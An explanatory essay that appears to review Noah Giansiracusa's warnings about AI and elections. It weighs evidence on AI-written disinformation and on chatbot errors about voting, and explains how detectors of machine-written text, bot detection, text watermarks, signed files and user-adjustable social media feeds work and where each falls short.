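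The warning that misinformation campaigns would become cheaper was right. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were trying to place almost 100 fabricated stories, by seven imaginary reporters, in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. The operatives had used ChatGPT to invent the reporters and write the stories, and legitimate outlets published some of them, according to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. Using these outlets also helped the operatives reach an audience, since the outlets already had readers. Nobody has shown that the stories changed any votes.

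The evidence for false consensus is thinner. Operators in Taiwan and India used AI to vary mass posts, and one experiment found that people took such posts for real agreement, but nobody has traced an election result to it. Simon and Altay doubt that flooding has much effect in Western democracies, where most people get their news from a few sources they trust. They say it could matter more where people are unsure whom to trust.

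The warning about tailored chatbots combines two claims, that tailoring makes messages more persuasive and that conversation does. Tailoring seems to add little. In research that Simon and Altay cite, messages written by GPT-4 did persuade people, but messages targeted at the individual reader were not statistically more persuasive than general ones. Conversation is more effective. Talking with a language model has reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories and changed their views on vaccines and climate. But the researchers paid their participants, whereas a campaign would have to find voters willing to argue with its bot.

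Campaigns may not need their own bots if voters already consult chatbots on their own. Xinhua describes a new business of advising candidates on how to shape what AI says about them, and quotes Eric Wilson of the Center for Campaign Innovation, a right-leaning group, as saying, "We're campaigning for the AI vote now". This approach, which the 2023 analysis did not predict, is cheaper than running a chatbot.

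His warning about chatbot errors came true most clearly. In 2024, expert testers judged about half of AI models' answers to voters' questions inaccurate, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, and one model generated the false claim that Californians could vote by text message. The day before the 2026 midterms, McQue (2026) reported in NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* on a much larger test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to the nonprofit's founder in Gardner (2026), *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, researchers took common questions from Google's autocomplete, put them to seven AI tools and analyzed 151,872 answers. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could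 have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic told McQue that some of Claude's safeguards may have been off because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said the web version gave comparable results. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, report that a separate Princeton audit found that answers on when, where and how to vote were about 92 to 95% accurate. Chatbots did worse on harder tasks. The Washington Post asked six of them for voter guides for addresses in every US county, and one guide included a Missouri Senate race that didn't exist. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, found that such errors often came from websites that also seemed to be partly AI-generated.

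How much damage this did depends on how many people asked. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, in which 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 12% to find out how to vote. Pew, which asked only about actual use, found that 8% had turned to a chatbot for information about the election. If 12% of adults each asked one question and 5.9% of the answers were misleading, about seven adults in a thousand would have received a misleading answer. That is a rough guess, since some people ask several questions, some never carry out their plans and others check the answer elsewhere. That would be a lot of people, but the errors would change a result only if they kept more of one side's voters from voting than the other's, which none of these tests measured.

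His warning about the loss of trust is the hardest to assess. Bode and Groome describe survey data showing that election officials worry AI content will undermine confidence in elections, but their worry doesn't show that it has. Research on news gives the warning some support. Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis of more than 194,000 people in 40 countries, which found that people are good at telling true news from false but tend to doubt true news too much. More fakes could easily increase that doubt.

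Norden told Hendrix that many election officials no longer trust the federal government, partly because of the administration's false claims about elections and partly because the people they used to work with have lost their jobs. Any effect of AI on trust would be hard to separate from these other causes. Simon and Altay argue that alarm about AI and elections may itself reduce trust in democracy, a criticism that would also apply to the Brennan Center analysis.

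## Does he think detection and watermarking can help?

Giansiracusa thinks detection and watermarking can help, but how much they help depends on the method. In 2022 he doubted that anyone could reliably recognize machine-written text from its wording alone. A year later he wanted the law to make companies watermark the text their chatbots produce, so that people wouldn't have to guess whether a machine wrote it.

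### Counting surprising words

The detection method Giansiracusa described in 2022 comes from a 2019 paper by Rowan Zellers and colleagues. It uses a language model to compute how probable each word in a suspect text is, given the words before it. People choose improbable words more often than models do, so a text with very few of them probably came from a machine.

Shannon's log₂(1/*p*) measures how surprising a word is, where *p* is the probability the model gives it. In the example of the dog that likes to play, "fetch" carries 1 bit, and "chase" and "rough" carry 2 each. If the model wrote the sentence, the surprise at this point would average 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. A person might write "The dog likes to play dead". The simplified example gives "dead" no probability, but a real model gives some probability to thousands of words, and if "dead" had a probability of 1/64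 it would carry 6 bits. One such word proves little, since the model would also pick it one time in 64. Over several hundred words, the averages for human and machine writing become easier to tell apart.

Giansiracusa wrote that this works reasonably well if the model doing the scoring is very similar to the one that wrote the text. If a different model instead gives "fetch" a probability of 1/8 and the other two words 1/16 each, the same three words carry 3, 4 and 4 bits, and the average rises from 1.5 to 3.5. The machine's sentence then looks more than twice as surprising and may pass for a person's. Scoring text with a different model can never lower its average surprise, and usually raises it. By 2022 there were many variants of GPT-3, and more kept appearing, so he judged the method "not too practical".

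Commercial detectors have since performed better on text from many models than this would suggest. Jabarian and Imas tested three of them, GPTZero, Originality.ai and Pangram, on text from several language models. According to Chicago Booth, all three were at least reasonably good on medium-length and long passages but less accurate on passages of under 50 words. Many social media posts are that short, including the varied comments that operators in Taiwan and India used to fake a consensus. Detectors are therefore better suited to checking student essays or forged news articles than short comments posted by large numbers of bots.

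A 2019 Brookings report made a more pessimistic forecast about video than Giansiracusa's, predicting that within a decade software would be unable to detect the best deepfakes. A detector does the same job as the discriminator in a GAN, so a forger can train a generator against it. After researchers noticed that people in deepfakes blinked oddly, forgers corrected the fault within months. The forecast still has three years to run, and many fakes are made carelessly enough to catch.

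### Watching what accounts do

In September 2020 Facebook and Twitter announced that they had found a group of accounts spreading disinformation about Joe Biden. The Russian government ran the accounts, which supposedly belonged to Americans but showed invented faces. Giansiracusa points out that the platforms detected the accounts from the pattern of friends, followers and actions that connected them, not from the photos.

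This kind of evidence stays useful as generative AI improves, because a more realistic face or a more fluent post doesn't change who is connected to whom. Facebook's bot detector, which the company described in November 2020, used more than 20,000 variables about an account and the accounts around it. Facebook kept most of them secret but said they included the ages and genders of a user's friends and how those friends were connected. Engineers first trained the network roughly on a large set of accounts labeled by software, then refined it on a small set labeled by hand.

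Facebook removed over 5 billion accounts with this system in 2020. Late that year, it estimated that about 5% of its active users were still fake, which would be roughly 150 million accounts on a platform of 3 billion users. An operator who buys old accounts, or slowly builds up a bot's social connections, could presumably get past some of these checks.

Giansiracusa was much less hopeful about judging a story purely by how it spreads, an approach he called "largely quixotic". Patterns of spread vary by period, region, platform and topic, and he thought high rates of false positives were unavoidable. The approach is appealing because the *Science* study of Twitter found that true stories seldom passed through more than 10 successive layers of retweets, while the most viral false ones reached 20. Researchers have trained classifiers on patterns like these, some with quite sophisticated geometry,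 without using the text of the stories.

Suppose 10,000 of a million stories are false, and a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the true ones. It would flag 9,000 false stories and 49,500 true ones. If a platform deleted every flagged story, about 85% of what it removed would be true. Giansiracusa does think the same signals are useful for deciding what human moderators should look at first. A post that is already under suspicion and starting to go viral would move up the queue, and a mistake would waste only a few minutes of a moderator's time.

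### What a detection rate leaves out

Facebook executives, including Mark Zuckerberg, repeatedly told Congress and the public that the company's success rate at automatically detecting hate speech was around 94%. Giansiracusa found that this was a percentage of only the hateful posts Facebook removed. Its algorithms had found 94% of those, and users had reported the rest. Leaked documents showed that the company removed only about 3 to 5% of all hate speech on Facebook, and as little as half a percent in some places.

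Of every 1,000 hateful posts, then, Facebook might have removed 40. Its algorithms would have found about 38 of those, which is roughly 94% of the posts removed but less than 4% of all the hateful posts.

Facebook replied that it also ranks probable violations lower in its feed, in addition to removing content. The company preferred to measure prevalence, the percentage of content users see that is hate speech, and Giansiracusa accepted that it had reduced this quite effectively.

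The same question about denominators applies to anyone selling a detector of AI text. "99% accurate" could mean that the tool catches 99% of AI writing or that it clears 99% of human writing. You can't tell from either figure what share of its accusations are right, because that also depends on how much of the text being checked is AI-written.

In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, Requarth describes several disputes over Pangram's detector. It had flagged *Shy Girl*, a novel that the publisher Hachette canceled, and a column in the *New York Times*. Researchers, four of them Pangram employees, had also run it on 250,000 newspaper articles and reported that 9% contained AI-generated text. If the detector caught every such article and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, a rate invented here for illustration, about 2,300 of the 22,500 flagged articles would be false alarms. The true share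 would be about 8%, close to the reported 9%. A detector can therefore be good enough to estimate how much AI text is around but still be a poor basis for accusing one writer.

### What he and Panditharatne proposed in 2023

In a June 2023 Brennan Center analysis, Panditharatne and Giansiracusa proposed detection as one safeguard among many. They wanted the federal government to fund research on detecting deepfakes and coordinated bots, and to develop accurate tools for state and local election offices. They asked platforms to label deepfakes that could influence elections and to remove coordinated bots. They also wanted AI developers to filter out election falsehoods and limit their interfaces to make such content harder to mass-produce.

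Other proposals would help voters recognize a reliable source without examining the content. Platforms would give election officials' accounts a unique icon, since Twitter's gray checkmark for governments didn't clearly cover local election offices. Disclosure rules for political advertising would extend to paid influencers and many more online ads, and would require disclosing the use of AI. The AI disclosure proposal has made little progress, judging by how few AI campaign videos carried a disclosure in 2026.

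Giansiracusa and his co-author were cautious about watermarks and digital signatures, listing making them mandatory among several options that "merit deliberation and debate". He had been much firmer three months earlier in *Three Easy Ways to Make AI Chatbots Safer*, which he wrote alone for Scientific American. He called OpenAI's own tool for detecting ChatGPT's writing "terribly unreliable" and argued that Congress should require watermarks instead of hoping companies would add them. Each developer would register its chatbot and watermark with a federal agency such as the Federal Trade Commission. Anyone could then paste a passage into a public website and see which chatbots had probably written it. He also wanted companies to be required to publish the text they train chatbots on and the guidelines they give to the people who rate the answers.

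The op-ed was about chatbots, while the joint analysis also covers images, audio and video, which may explain some of the difference. These are his latest known statements on watermarking.

### How a text watermark works

A text watermark slightly changes how often a chatbot uses certain words. In one common design, the software uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, then makes the green words more likely. Suppose that after "The dog likes to play", the word "fetch" has a probability of one half, and "chase" and "rough" have one quarter each. If "chase" and "rough" are green, "fetch" is red, and the software doubles the weight of green words, all three end up with a probability of one third. Each continuation still makes sense, so the reader notices nothing. The division changes at every word, so no word is always favored.

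Anyone with the key can recreate the divisions and count the green words. A 200-word text without the watermark will have about 100 by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7. If it has 140, that is more than five standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million times. Nobody needs to guess which model wrote the text or run that model again, so the watermark avoids the problem that put Giansiracusa off the older method.

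Watermark detection still needs enough words. A 25-word post with the same proportion of green words would contain 17 or 18 of them, and unmarked text reaches 18 about 2% of the time. Checking a million human posts of that length would therefore produce about 20,000 false alarms. The method also has little opportunity to favor green words when only one next word makes sense, as in an address or a quotation.

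People can also remove the signal by having another language model reword the text. That model chooses words without the key, so the surplus of green words shrinks. In *Detecting AI fingerprints*, Srinivasan (2024) considers watermarks more accurate and harder to erase than the alternatives, but says a motivated person can still degrade them. Each developer can detect only its own watermark, so a teacher or journalist would have to check with every company. Giansiracusa's registry would solve that, but a public website would also help forgers, who could keep rewording a text until the site no longer recognized it.

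Image watermarks hide the signal in tiny changes to many pixels, and they have the same weakness. The University of Waterloo paper *Watermarks cannot defend against deepfakes* (2025) showed that an attacker can remove any AI image watermark without knowing its design, or even whether the image has one. The EFF, a digital rights group, thinks watermarking is unlikely to work, but the research survey *SoK* (2024) says it can play a crucial role against deception, though it is "not a silver bullet". The disagreement is partly about whom the watermark has to stop, since it could identify most of the AI material that people post carelessly and still fail against an intelligence service.

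### How a signed file works

A digital signature lets an honest publisher prove where a file came from, rather than marking what is artificial. The publisher's software reduces the file to a short code, called a hash, and signs the hash with a private key that only the publisher has. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, so the check fails, and a forger without the private key can't make a valid new signature.

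Adobe's Content Credentials apply this idea to a file's history, recording when someone created and edited it and whether AI may have been used. An Adobe spokesperson told Axios in *AI's detection gap opens new vulnerabilities* (2024) that the credentials "aren't meant to be a detection tool" for fakes. A missing credential proves nothing, since most genuine files don't have one and a screenshot doesn't carry it over. Tech Policy Press' *Synthetic Media Policy* warns that skilled people can also exploit these methods to make a real image look synthetic or a synthetic one look real.

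Even a perfect signature only shows who issued a file. In Gabon, it would have confirmed that the video of Ali Bongo came from the government, which nobody doubted. The White House could have signed its altered photo of Nekima Levy Armstrong, and the signature would have been valid. Signatures would be more useful against an announcement falsely attributed to an election office, if the office signs everything it publishes and voters' phones check the signatures automatically.

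### People who don't cooperate

Panditharatne and Giansiracusa acknowledged in 2023 that a law on watermarks wouldn't reach the people it was most needed for, because anyone can download an open model, remove its safeguards and run it without supervision. They argued that regulating companies' own apps would still have a large effect, because huge numbers of people would go on using them.

The reply is reasonable for ordinary users, and it also applies to some serious operators. The Iranians who invented seven reporters in 2026 used ChatGPT, although they could have used something else. But if every commercial chatbot watermarked its text, careful operators would have a reason to switch. According to the same analysis, researchers could already train small models that ran on a laptop and were nearly as good as large ones.

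Companies haven't marked their own products' output consistently either. OpenAI put a visible mark on videos from its Sora app, but by October 2025 some tools could remove it almost perfectly, according to Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025). Videos from the more powerful Sora 2 Pro had no mark. Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks fake videos online, guessed that 90% of people wouldn't spot a really good fake on first viewing. OpenAI has since moved to discontinue Sora, according to AARP's *AI Slop Is Dangerous. Here's How to Detect It*, but similar tools remain easy to use.

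Visible labels have problems too. *In Transparency We Trust?* (Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh, 2024) rates them poorly because bad actors can easily avoid them and a label may not undo the harm. Meta labeled posts based on technical signals in the files and admitted that its labels didn't always match what people expected or give enough context. A video can also lose its label, as happened with the one of Biden announcing a draft.

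The European Union's AI Act requires AI-generated content to be marked. In the United States, President Biden's executive order on AI only called for guidance on watermarking, as Carnegie Mellon University's *Watermarked LLMs Offer Benefits, but Leading Strategies Come With Tradeoffs* notes. President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The False Positives of AI Watermarking* argues that such laws could backfire, because people would trust unmarked fakes more. If half of 1,000 pictures are fake and a law gets 400 of the 500 fakes marked, only 100 of the 600 unmarked pictures are fake, so a viewer is right to trust an unmarked picture more than before. But those 100 will disproportionately come from people who went out of their way to avoid the mark. How much harm they do depends on whether viewers treat a missing mark as a hint or as proof that a picture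 is real, which is hard to predict.

### Letting users change the feed

In March 2022, a year before his watermark proposal, Giansiracusa asked Facebook in the *Boston Globe* to let users see and change the weights its feed gives to likes, comments, shares and other reactions. This approach doesn't require anyone to know where a post came from. He explained the idea further that May in The Markup's *Shopping for an Algorithm* (2022). Someone who hates political arguments with strangers could turn down long comments and angry reactions and turn up posts from close friends. People who get a lot of harassment could make the feed penalize probable rule violations more heavily.

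Users would also get on/off switches for the personal data used in the predictions, such as their demographics. In the *Notices* he wanted Congress to require such switches on all large platforms that rank information with data-driven algorithms. For people who don't want to adjust settings, he suggested presets like "news junkie" or "friends and family", similar to those on a television.

In the earlier made-up feed example, the false post scored 0.60 and the true one 0.20. If a user cut the weights on comments and shares from 5 to 1, the false post would still rank higher, with 0.16 to the true post's 0.12. The true post ranks higher only if the weight on comments and shares falls below about 0.56. With a cut that large, the user would also see fewer of the good discussions.

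Giansiracusa called adjustable feeds a compromise, because Facebook would still rank posts by engagement rather than chronologically, as Frances Haugen wanted. He said he didn't know what their overall effect would be, but described them as "a small step in the right direction". When interviewer Julia Angwin asked whether they would deepen polarization, he answered that people were already leaving for separate platforms, and that adjustable feeds could at least let neighbors who disagree stay on the same one and still see each other's posts.

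A person who enjoys conspiracy theories could use the same controls to see more of them, and many people never change a default setting. So the proposal probably does more for users who already want a better feed than for those most exposed to falsehoods. But unlike watermarks, it works equally well on crude fakes, posts by human trolls and the output of open models.

Parts of the idea now exist. When Angwin spoke to Giansiracusa, the EU had just adopted the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to offer at least one feed that isn't based on the user's behavior. Tech Policy Press' *Algorithms Don't Make the Rules* describes how Bluesky users can build their own feeds with third-party tools or follow feeds that others have made. In a *Time* excerpt from *Robin Hood Math*, quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *How the Secret Algorithms Behind Social Media Actually Work* (2025), Giansiracusa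 compares low-quality posts to junk food. The more people click on such posts, the more they see, until their feeds become "endless streams of digital dreck".
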